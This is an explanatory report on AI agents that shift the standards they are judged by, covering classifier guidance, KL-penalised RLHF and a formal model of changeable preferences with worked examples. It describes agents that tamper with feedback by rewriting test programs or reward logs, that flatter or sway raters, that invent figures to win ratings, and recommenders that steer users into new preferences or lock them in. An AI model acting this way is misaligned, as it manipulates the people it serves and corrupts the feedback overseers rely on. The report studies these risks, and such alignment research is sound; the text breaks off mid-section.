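# AI agents that change the standards by which they are judged

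## The guided-image analogy and the assumption of a fixed judge

AI developers usually improve a system by scoring its output and steering it towards higher scores. The judge is whatever does the scoring, such as a classifier (a program that assigns labels to inputs), a test program, a paid rater or an ordinary user. A program that draws pictures normally has no effect on its judge, so the same classifier scores the first picture and the thousandth. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions on somebody's behalf, can change the standard its judge applies to its later actions. For example, it may talk every day with the people who rate it, or have permission to edit the files that hold its test results.

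This difference is relevant to a long-running dispute about AI risk. Image generators draw convincing human faces, although nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look right. This gives some people hope that machines can learn human values, which nobody can write down either. The guidance analogy is the argument that an agent steered by learned values, and kept close to human behaviour, will act acceptably, much as guided image models draw acceptable faces.

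### Learned faces and learned values

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that human value is fragile, meaning that if a machine's goals leave out one component of it, the future the machine prefers may be nearly worthless to people. In his best-known example, a machine with every human value except boredom might repeat a single, otherwise perfect moment forever.

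Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that the example shows only what happens when somebody sets a component to zero, and implies little about the small errors to expect from a system that learns from a great deal of data. Faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet on thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of computer-generated portraits, Grace found almost no faces with an obviously odd shape, let alone noseless ones. Grace did once see a face of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare. Grace's point is that machine learning doesn't work like a child who draws a face from memory and may forget the nose, or a person who lists human values from memory and may forget boredom.

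Grace also treats the matter as one of distance between the intended values and the learned ones. The gap need not be zero, because people's values differ, and even one person might reach different values after different courses of reflection. It only has to be small enough, and more training data should shrink it. Grace concedes one large exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that behaves as if it had the intended values until it is free to pursue others. In that case the gap could be almost any size. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a similar argument in a podcast interview. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he asked why systems that can recognise faces and fly helicopters shouldn't also come to understand human preferences.

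Critics mostly accepted that machines can learn what faces look like, but replied that the image a machine scores as most face-like would not look human. If you start from any image and keep adjusting the pixels to raise a face classifier's score, you usually get a garbled pattern that no person would take for a face. The classifier learned to sort the pictures in its training data, so its scores mean little for images very different from those. The critics said that an agent resembles this search more than it resembles the portrait website. People want agents because agents look for actions that score well, and a hard enough search will find actions that the judge is wrong to score highly.

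Defenders of the analogy replied that nobody draws faces that way, which was a good answer, at least about pictures. Image models sample, meaning that they pick a picture at random, with likely pictures coming up more often than unlikely ones. Extra computing power in training makes the samples more realistic rather than more extreme. The portrait website used an older technique, the generative adversarial network, with no guidance towards a chosen label. But the defenders relied on diffusion models, which by 2022 had become the leading way to generate images on request. Those models do use a judge, so how they work matters to the analogy.

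### How a classifier guides a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture remains. In the simplified account in *Guidance* (2022), each step moves the image in the direction that raises its likelihood fastest, then adds some fresh noise. Without the fresh noise, the process would tend to get stuck at peaks of the distribution instead of moving among plausible pictures and stopping at one.

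To steer this process, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a separate classifier on noisy images. For an image x and a label y, such as "malamute", the classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability that the label fits. At every step the sampler computes which change to the pixels would most increase log p(y|x). It multiplies that change by a number s, the guidance scale, and shifts the next image accordingly. The distribution at which this procedure aims is

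p(x) · p(y|x)^s

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here p(x) is the probability of the picture under the image model alone. With s = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and it gives the distribution of pictures that carry the label. With s = 0 the classifier has no influence.

A small example shows the effect of larger values of s. Suppose the classifier gives picture A a score of 0.9 and picture B a score of 0.6, while the image model makes B a hundred times as likely as A. At s = 1, B is still about 67 times as likely as A. At s = 10 it is only 1.7 times as likely, and at s = 20 A is about 33 times as likely as B. The image model also keeps the sampler from drawing inputs on which the classifier's scores are meaningless. Suppose a pattern of static fools the classifier into giving it a perfect score of 1. At s = 10, the scores make the static about 165 times more likely relative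 to B, but if the image model makes it a billion times less likely than B, the sampler will still almost never draw it.

The formula describes the aim, which multiplying a classifier's gradient by s only approximates. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that exact steering would need a look-ahead function, which works out from a half-finished picture how well the possible finished pictures will score. For example, one half-finished picture might have an even chance of becoming a perfect malamute or a complete failure, while another is certain to become a doubtful case scoring 0.5. An ordinary classifier rates the two the same, but at a high s the exact calculation rates the first much higher.

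In practice, Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a classifier while looking wrong or unremarkable to a person. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, does describe a noticeable loss of diversity alongside the gain in visual quality. The critics' worry still has some basis here, though. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that one can read classifier guidance as an adversarial attack on the classifier, since the sampler follows the same gradients an attacker would use. That paper's method uses no separate classifier and instead combines two estimates from diffusion models, one of which takes the label into account.

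### The same formula in language models

Developers of chatbots and agents use different terms for nearly the same thing. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each output or action in a given situation. A reward is a number that scores the output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of texts and say which they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict those preferences and use it as the judge when training the language model.

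Reward alone is a poor target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a policy that maximises only reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, although a person who asks for a second story wants a different one.

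The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the behavioural prior, π0, which is the model's distribution over outputs before this training and comes largely from human text. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. KL(π, π0) is the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)) over outputs x drawn from the new policy. Training then maximises

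J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π0)

where r(x) is the reward, E[r(x)] is its average over the policy's outputs, and β sets the price of each unit of distance. The best policy under this objective is

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line. Putting π* into the objective turns it into J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating: the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

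If r(x) = log p(y|x) and β = 1/s, then exp(r(x)/β) becomes p(y|x)^s, as in the guidance formula. The target distributions for guided images and for agents trained with a KL penalty therefore have the same mathematical form. For this reason, Uehara and colleagues treat conditioning on a label as a special case of reward maximisation, with their version of β equal to 1 for ordinary conditioning.

It also shows that each side in the dispute was partly right. Guided sampling does solve a maximisation problem, but it optimises a whole distribution, with a penalty for departing from the prior, rather than searching for the single highest-scoring image. Yet as β shrinks towards zero (or s grows), the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the prior allows at all, which is the search the critics described. The method's safety depends on how the developer sets β or s and on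 how good the prior is.

On the second point, critics also argued that guidance towards faces works because faces are common in the training pictures. They predicted that a model trained on every kind of picture except faces, and then guided towards faces, would struggle to produce anything but nightmarish images. The most valuable plans for an agent might likewise be ones that no human has tried. This is a serious limit on the analogy, but it concerns what the agent can usefully do while it stays near the prior.

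Real training also only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. In the experiment it cites, the penalty raised the score from the reward model at a given distance but did not improve true quality.

### What happens when the judge can move

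The analogy treats the judge as a fixed function of the output, since r(x) and p(y|x) depend on x and on nothing that x might have altered. Korbak and colleagues remark that their language-model setting has no "notion of state", so each text gets a score and nothing carries over to the next. The assumption is accurate for a frozen classifier and for a round of RLHF in which the reward model stays frozen. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier does take the noise level as an input, so it applies a different function at each step, but training fixes all those functions before image generation begins.

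The assumption of a fixed judge stops being accurate when an agent works among the people and programs that evaluate it. A person's judgment depends on their current preferences, beliefs and moods, which together make up the evaluating state, θ. The reward for an action x is then closer to r(x, θ), and today's action can affect tomorrow's θ. A formula that ranks outputs by r(x) leaves out this effect. The defenders' point about sampling and the critics' point about extreme inputs also leave it out, because both concern the score that an existing judge gives to an output.

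An agent could change how it is judged in at least three ways. It could change what its users want, as when a recommender system gradually gives people a taste for the material that is easiest for it to supply. It could sway evaluators, such as by persuading a human rater, or another AI model that grades its work, that a certain kind of answer deserves high marks. And it could tamper with the feedback channel by rewriting a test program or altering the log from which developers compute the reward, which need not involve changing anyone's mind. In each case, the agent's scores rise even though the original judge would not have rated its work any higher.

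Training that adds up reward over many steps can reinforce actions that happen to shift θ, if those shifts lead to more reward later. The agent doesn't need a secret plan for this to occur. Whether and how often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

Changing a judge is easily confused with the more familiar problem of exploiting one. An agent exploits a judge by finding an output that the unchanged judge scores too highly, whereas it changes a judge by acting so that later outputs are judged by a different standard. Imagine an agent that summarises reports for a busy manager, who rates each summary out of ten. One day the agent includes a precise and impressive figure that isn't in the report, and the manager, who has no time to check, gives the summary a nine. The agent has exploited the manager, who has the same standards as before but has misapplied them. Suppose instead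 that the agent supplies six months of breezy, accurate, one-paragraph summaries, and the manager loses patience with detail. None of these summaries misled the manager, but they have changed the manager's standards, so a careful two-page summary that would have earned a nine in January gets a five in June.

The example suggests a rough test, in which the judge scores the same set of outputs before and after the agent works. Exploitation alone does not change those scores. If they shift, the judge's standards have changed, but showing that the agent caused the change requires a comparison group, since managers also lose patience for other reasons. A single act can both exploit the judge and change the judge's standards. Flattery, for example, may win an undeserved high mark now and make the user more inclined to trust the agent later.

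The two problems need different fixes. Human judgments of text are inconsistent. In two RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons, which leaves an agent plenty of room to exploit the judge. Defenders of the guidance analogy sensibly propose to keep retraining the judge as the agent improves. New ratings can teach a reward model to give invented figures low scores. But if the agent has changed the raters' standards, new ratings will teach the reward model those changed standards. Keeping the agent close to human behaviour may not help either, because humans routinely flatter and persuade one another.

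Some changes to a judge are welcome, and a few are the purpose of the interaction. A student who works with a good mathematics tutor learns what a proof requires, and will then give poor marks to the loose explanations that seemed satisfying in the first week. By the test above, the tutor has changed the judge, which is what the student asked for. A rule against ever affecting raters would forbid teaching and most honest advice. Formal definitions of influence therefore start from what a person's preferences would have become if the agent had done nothing, but that baseline alone can't separate the tutor from a manipulator.

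## Formal models of preferences that an agent can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with an AI assistant that receives conflicting instructions from the same person. Alice, who has health problems, asks the assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. A few weeks later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Whichever instruction it follows, it disobeys Alice. In the paper's worse version of this dilemma, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. It might have learned that soothing her worries about her health earns a higher score than months of nagging her about vegetables. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling sincerely content about it, which she might have found horrifying when she made the first request.

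The standard mathematical description of an agent, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that stays the same throughout. It therefore cannot represent an agent that changes the standards by which it is judged. Carroll and colleagues extended it to the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), in which the agent's actions can also change the person who scores them.

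### The Dynamic Reward MDP

A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the set of evaluating states θ that the person could be in.
- A, the actions open to the agent.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), the transition rule. It gives the probability of each next state of the world and the person together, so one action can both fetch a burger and change how Alice feels about burgers.
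- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), a reward function for each θ.

Because each θ has its own reward function, the model can represent how a person in one state evaluates actions that occur while they are in another. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what friends should do when that person is drunk, and the drunk person may disagree. In practice, R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning technique would infer from a person in state θ. Such techniques pick up moods and biases along with considered preferences, so a change of reward function in the model may sometimes be only a change of mood.

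A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the horizon H, the number of steps that count towards the agent's reward. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach, there is no need to choose between them. Otherwise the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide whose judgment counts by choosing a utility function U(ξ) over whole histories ξ.

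You can also do without the new formalism and make θ part of the state in an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove that once you have chosen U, you can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP by storing the full history in the state. But you still have to decide which θ to use to score each step.

The model defines influence relative to a policy, π_noop, that always does nothing. The sequence of evaluating states that a person passes through is ξ^θ = (θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}). The *natural reward evolution*, P(ξ^θ | π_noop), is the distribution of these sequences when the agent does nothing. A policy π influences the person if P(ξ^θ | π) differs from P(ξ^θ | π_noop). An objective has an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

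This definition covers accidental side effects as well as deliberate campaigns, whereas definitions that use causal diagrams mostly leave side effects out. But it is strict in that there is no incentive if even one optimal policy leaves the person alone.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example has one person, Bob, and an AI system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. In his natural state, where he starts, Bob rates conspiracy content −100 and inaction +10. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of it +100 and inaction −100. If the system stops showing it, Bob returns to his natural state at the next step. Natural Bob would want the system never to show him the content, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist would want the system always to show it. No policy is optimal for both, so the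 case is normatively ambiguous.

Now let the system maximise real-time reward, meaning that Bob scores each step as he is at that step. Over H steps, inaction earns 10H. Constant conspiracy content earns −100 for the first step and +100 for every later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Inaction wins at one step (10 against −100) and at two (20 against 0). At three steps, influence earns 100 against 30, and at ten it earns 800 against 100. (An appendix to the paper lists the influence as optimal at every horizon, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

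Bob's ratings are accurate throughout, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would change nothing. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement from clicks optimize something close to this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Not everyone will agree that the result is bad. If the scores measure how well Bob's life is going, then the conspiracy theorist's life is going very well and the system was right to create him. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the scores assumes two things that philosophers and economists dispute: that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, and that +100 represents the same amount of value for both Bobs. Natural Bob couldn't protect himself by rating the content far lower, at −100,000 say, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response, and both could keep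 making their ratings more extreme indefinitely.

An appendix gives a better argument. Suppose a person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence in the original state, and 25 to inaction and 20 to influence in the changed state. The person prefers inaction in both states. But only continued influence keeps the person in the changed state, where even the disliked action earns 20 a step, so maximizing real-time reward means influencing the person at every step but the last. The higher scores could mean that the person is better off in the changed state, as a defender might insist, but they would be exactly the same if the person had only started scoring more generously.

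### Derek the poet and the frozen judge

The obvious fix is for developers to learn what the person wants at the start and score everything afterward by those initial preferences, so that the agent gains nothing by changing anyone's standards. Training against a reward model that developers fit only once works roughly like this. Of the approaches here, it is the closest to guiding an image generator with a frozen classifier.

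The approach works if developers learn Bob's preferences while he is in his natural state, and the system then leaves him alone. But if he is a conspiracy theorist at the time, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, where an agent unnaturally keeps a person in one evaluating state. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model learned the preferences of a user, Charlie, when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, since a locked-in Bob will sincerely ask for more of the same.

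An agent can lock in a person's preferences without persuasion, by preventing experiences that might change them. The paper describes a variant of the cooking game Overcooked in which a player likes carrying plates, has never tried carrying onions, and enjoys each task more after doing it. A robot partner that scores everything by the player's initial tastes does best by never letting the player deliver an onion, even when delivering one would help the team, because the player might come to like it.

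Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step. (The example comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.) By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, so serving those preferences means causing him to lose them. The −10 could be replaced by any lower number, so a policy judged only by someone's initial preferences can leave them arbitrarily unhappy by their later ones.

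A frozen judge removes the direct gain from changing people's standards, but the agent may still change them as a side effect of doing what the judge scores highly. This is a problem for the guidance analogy even in its most favourable case, because a career plan changes the person it is for much more than a picture that scores well with a frozen classifier would.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward and initial reward. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score the person would give step t in state θ, sums over t run from 0 to H − 1, and P_noop is a probability when the agent does nothing.

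| Objective | What the agent maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | E[Σ R(t; θ_t)] | The person living through each moment should judge it | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final | E[Σ R(t; θ_H)] | People judge best with hindsight | Only the last state counts, so any way of winning the person over pays |
| Initial | E[Σ R(t; θ_0)] | The agent can't gain by changing later judgments | Lock-in, or influence as a side effect |
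| Natural-shift | E[Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) · R(t; θ)] | People change anyway, and their natural course should count | No credit for improving on that course, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time | E[Σ R(t; θ_t)], using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic | E[R(t; θ_t)], one step at a time | The agent ignores any later benefit of influence | Some influence pays at once, and the agent can't plan |
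| Privileged | E[Σ R(t; θ*)] for one chosen θ* | Some states are better placed to judge | Somebody must choose θ*, and the agent may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: an efficient policy among those that every θ rates at least as highly as inaction | Avoids harm by anyone's standards | One dissenting state can block everything |

Final reward does even worse with Bob than real-time reward. With a horizon of one step, the best policy under real-time reward doesn't influence him, but the best policy under final reward does, because Bob approves of the influence afterwards. With Derek, the best policy under final reward keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, so he goes back to being an ambitious man who isn't a poet and looks back on all the poetry with approval.

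Carroll and colleagues see ordinary RLHF for chatbots as similar to final reward. A rater reads a whole response and judges it in the state of mind it has produced, so flattery or an authoritative tone may raise the rating. This comparison is a stretch, as they partly concede. It treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step that can change the rater's preferences, and it assumes that raters return to a common starting state before each new response. If they do, the chatbot is exploiting a temporary state without changing their standards in any lasting way. If you count each response as a single step, the same training looks like myopic reward. The DR-MDP is a more natural fit when developers train on feedback from long conversations with the same user. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply would then resemble real-time reward, and one rating at the end would resemble final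 reward.

These matches also assume that a system can tell from its inputs what state a person is in, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers enough people. If any of these assumptions fails, the learned reward mixes the preferences of different people in different states. Carroll and colleagues treat this mixture as a privileged reward that nobody chose on purpose, and they doubt that it would balance those preferences correctly by chance.

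The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in. It uses the states the person would have passed through without the agent, instead of their initial state. (Micah Carroll and three co-authors had tried it on a simulated recommender system in 2022.) Under this objective, the agent leaves Bob alone but still directs Derek to write poems, because he would have stayed ambitious without it. The constrained objective protects Derek, but it would also forbid the mathematics tutor's lessons.

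Someone who believes that each person has one "true" reward function may prefer the privileged objective, with θ* as the state that reveals it. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal of this sort, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues answer that developers could find such a function only by correcting for every bias in people's feedback, which earlier work has shown to be impossible in general, or by putting people into an ideal frame of mind that no one has ever been in. This argument is persuasive about what developers can do in practice, but it doesn't settle whether a true reward function exists.

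ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π as scored by the person in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better by the standards of one θ and at least as good by the standards of the rest. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is best, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the agent may encourage either career. ParetoUD thus allows some influence, which the constrained objective never does.

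With Bob, only inaction passes. That seems right, but the rule can be far too cautious, because the preferences a person would have in any one reachable state can rule out any option except inaction. The more ways there are to change a person, including ways that only a manipulator would use, the more sets of preferences the agent has to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and add that if nothing but inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

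The case against all eight objectives rests on small invented examples with numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose. These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Other objectives are also possible. Carroll and colleagues looked briefly at formulas from social choice theory, which studies how to combine different people's preferences, and didn't find that these formulas necessarily did better. They take some comfort in the fact that people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

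### Long and short horizons

Under real-time reward, Bob is safe at a horizon of one or two steps, which suggests keeping horizons short. Carroll and colleagues do prove that long ones are risky, at least in a simple class of cases. In these, the person has a starting state θ_0 and a changed state θ_Δ, there is no way back from θ_Δ, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the agent follows policy π from world state s with a person in state θ. Let s_0 be the world state at the start and s′ the one just after the change, and let Π_0 be the set of policies that never cause the change. Their Theorem 1 is that if some policy π satisfies

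r̄(π, s′, θ_Δ) − max_{π′ ∈ Π_0} r̄(π′, s_0, θ_0) > ε

for a positive ε, then real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently large horizon H.

If the agent can earn a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. This is because the change takes a limited number of steps, so the agent can lose only a limited number of points while making it, and afterwards it gains more than ε per step. For example, if the agent gives up 1,000 points to change the person and then earns one extra point per step, it has a net gain once more than 1,000 steps have passed after the change.

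The condition looks easy to meet, since the changed person need only be slightly easier to please, but the theorem's scope is limited. It does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the content stops. It describes the best possible policy, which training may never find. It also leaves out any KL penalty. If a penalty applies at each step where the agent departs from its behavioural prior, the total penalty for influencing the person may grow with the horizon too, and the proof no longer works without changes.

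Short horizons have a different weakness, which the paper illustrates with a recommender that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score at first, but it disillusions the user, who gives lower scores from then on. A system that looks only one step ahead always picks clickbait for a user who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show news until the last step, when losing the user's trust can no longer lower future scores. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues describe the attempt as a success. They also raise the hypothetical risk that a longer horizon might let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted, a strategy that takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to find.

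There is not always a single horizon beyond which influence becomes the better choice. In another constructed example, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better choice only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested this system at 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

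Developers can also misjudge how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but it based each choice on predicted watch time over the whole session. Each time engineers retrain such a predictor on the results of its own recommendations, they carry out one round of a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. With accurate predictions and a stable audience, repeated rounds lead to the same policy as explicit long-horizon training. Real predictions are imperfect and real audiences change, so nobody knows how close actual recommenders come to that policy.

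### What would have happened anyway

All these claims about influence depend on π_noop, and it's hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a real system. Researchers who study whether social media feeds amplify certain content have compared them with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. A feed could easily count as influential compared with one of these baselines but not another. In the clickbait example, doing nothing means showing ordinary news, a choice that Carroll and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The problem is worse for a chatbot. Silence might count as doing nothing, but the user would probably then ask a different chatbot.

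They reply that the baseline is still useful for theory, and that developers should be even more cautious where nobody can define it. This is a reasonable warning, but it gives developers nothing to measure, and nobody can apply the natural-shift, constrained or ParetoUD objectives without a baseline.

People's preferences also change a good deal without an agent's influence. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six of their own preferences before and after a new experience they had planned. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts may reflect inconsistent rating rather than real change, which makes it even harder to estimate a natural reward evolution.

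In the examples Carroll and colleagues give, the agent knows every reward function and how each action will change the person. They argue, correctly, that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective remains hard even with perfect knowledge. A real agent would also have to learn what the person's preferences are and how its actions change them. Li and colleagues tested 25 language models on simulated users with six months of chat history, in which a user might mention a life event but not the new preference that followed from it. One user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, and then wanted direct advice. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 (no longer among Anthropic's newest), chose the right one of five responses 52.8% of the time, and all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly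 across the wrong responses. Life events caused these changes, so the test measures whether models can track changes in preferences, not whether they cause them. Training can still reinforce a model for shifting a user's preferences even if the model tracks them poorly.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If the trainer nudges her to exercise anyway, she becomes energised, is glad of the nudges, and wants them to continue even when she's tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would nonetheless want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No formula based only on the mathematical structure can produce both results, because the two problems are mathematically identical.

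One objection is that the model is incomplete and should include anything relevant to the difference between Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that eliciting all such information from people would be very hard in practice. They also suggest letting people score changes in their preferences, so that natural Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist separately from objecting to the content. The argument shows that ratings and transition probabilities aren't enough to identify legitimate influence. It leaves open whether a richer record, such as one that includes whether the agent deceived anyone, would be enough.

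Philosophers debated how to treat people's changing preferences long before recommender systems existed. In a 1982 essay, Parfit considered judging a life "timelessly", giving no moment special weight, but rejected this as impractical because people always make judgments at a particular time. He later discussed a "present-aim theory", on which a person acts rationally by pursuing their current aims, which is roughly the initial-reward objective. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul doubted that a decision can be rational if it changes the standards by which the person will later assess it. In 2019, Richard Pettigrew proposed that people should take a weighted average over their past, present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues regard this as progress but point out that someone still has to set the weights, and that a person who resets them at every decision may make inconsistent plans.

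Paul and Sunstein suggested in 2019 that an outsider's nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. The influence on Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily pass that test. Pettigrew's stricter version requires people to judge both before and after the nudge that it is good for them, and Carroll and colleagues present ParetoUD as a generalisation of this version to long sequences of actions. ParetoUD rules out the influence on Bob, because he doesn't judge it good for him beforehand. But it also rules out the trainer's influence on Diana, because when she is tired she doesn't judge it good for her beforehand either.

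Several researchers have since tried to avoid summing preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant because they change and depend on context. It proposes that developers instead aim for a good assistant, as defined by standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant presumably wouldn't turn its clients into conspiracy theorists, even if doing so increased the sum of satisfied preferences. This is an attractive answer to the question of which θ should count, but some person or model still has to assess whether the assistant meets the standards, and the assistant may be able to sway that assessor too.

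RLHF depends on an assumption about how people's preferences determine their choice between two examples of behaviour, such as that they compare the total reward in each. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines whether developers can deliberately influence people to choose in the way that the learning method assumes. The developer changes how people rate behaviour so that the ratings are easier to learn from, which could be quite benign if the raters know about it.

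*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), the most direct successor to the DR-MDP, proposes treating alignment as a control problem in which developers regulate how an AI system changes people's preferences over time. Kanwal and Tran want these changes to be coherent, well informed and endorsed by the person on reflection, to stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and to leave people more capable when the future is uncertain. Much of the difficulty in Bob's and Diana's cases lies in judging whether a change meets such conditions. But the paper also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values, which might help to separate the two cases. Even on the couch, Diana may have a standing goal of getting fit that the nudge serves, whereas Bob had no prior commitment that conspiracy theories would serve. The layers are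 less helpful in Derek's case, because his deepest ambition is what makes him miserable.

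## Whether staying close to human behaviour protects the judge

Few people try to turn a friend into a conspiracy theorist. An agent that mostly does what people do should therefore rarely try it on Bob, even if his later approval would earn it a high reward. The agents in the last section's examples lack this defence because they choose freely among all possible policies. Developers often restrain real agents with a KL penalty, which penalises them for departing from a behavioural prior. In an image generator, the prior only has to keep the pictures natural. For the guidance analogy to hold for an agent, the prior must also stop the agent from changing its judge.

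In this second role, the prior works well against acts that people hardly ever perform, but it does much less to restrain flattery and persuasion, which people practise every day.

### Whole episodes and a moving judge

The KL formula from the first section ranks single outputs. An agent produces an episode, τ, which is the full sequence of its actions and the states that follow from them. Let π0(τ) be the probability of the episode under the behavioural prior, and U(τ) its total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each episode the probability

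π*(τ) = π0(τ) · exp(U(τ)/β) / Z

The proof is the same as for single outputs, with τ in place of x. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes it out for agents.

A change in the judge affects this formula only through U. Under real-time reward, U(τ) is the sum of R(t; θ_t), and under initial reward it is the sum of R(t; θ_0). The prior π0(τ) is the same in both cases. So the formula starts from human behaviour and reweights it by whichever judge scores each step. Under real-time reward, an episode gains weight when the agent makes its judge more generous, just as it does when the agent does better work. The penalty discourages only behaviour that is unusual for humans, and an agent can change people through ordinary behaviour.

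The formula needs a correction when luck is involved. Suppose β is 50 and a gamble pays 1,000 points one time in a hundred but otherwise loses 100, for an average of −89. Reweighting whole episodes would make the gamble about 5 million times more likely relative to a safe action worth 0, because it treats the luck as something the agent can choose. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the result as risk-seeking behaviour, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning. The correct version, set out in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), multiplies the prior probability of each action at each step by exp(Q/β), where Q is the immediate reward plus the average value of what follows. This makes the gamble about six times less likely relative to the safe action. The simple formula is exact in Bob's case because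 no luck is involved.

### Bob with a behavioural prior

The calculation below is this report's own. It uses Bob's rewards from Carroll and colleagues, whose model has no prior, except that natural Bob scores inaction at 0 instead of +10, which keeps the sums short.

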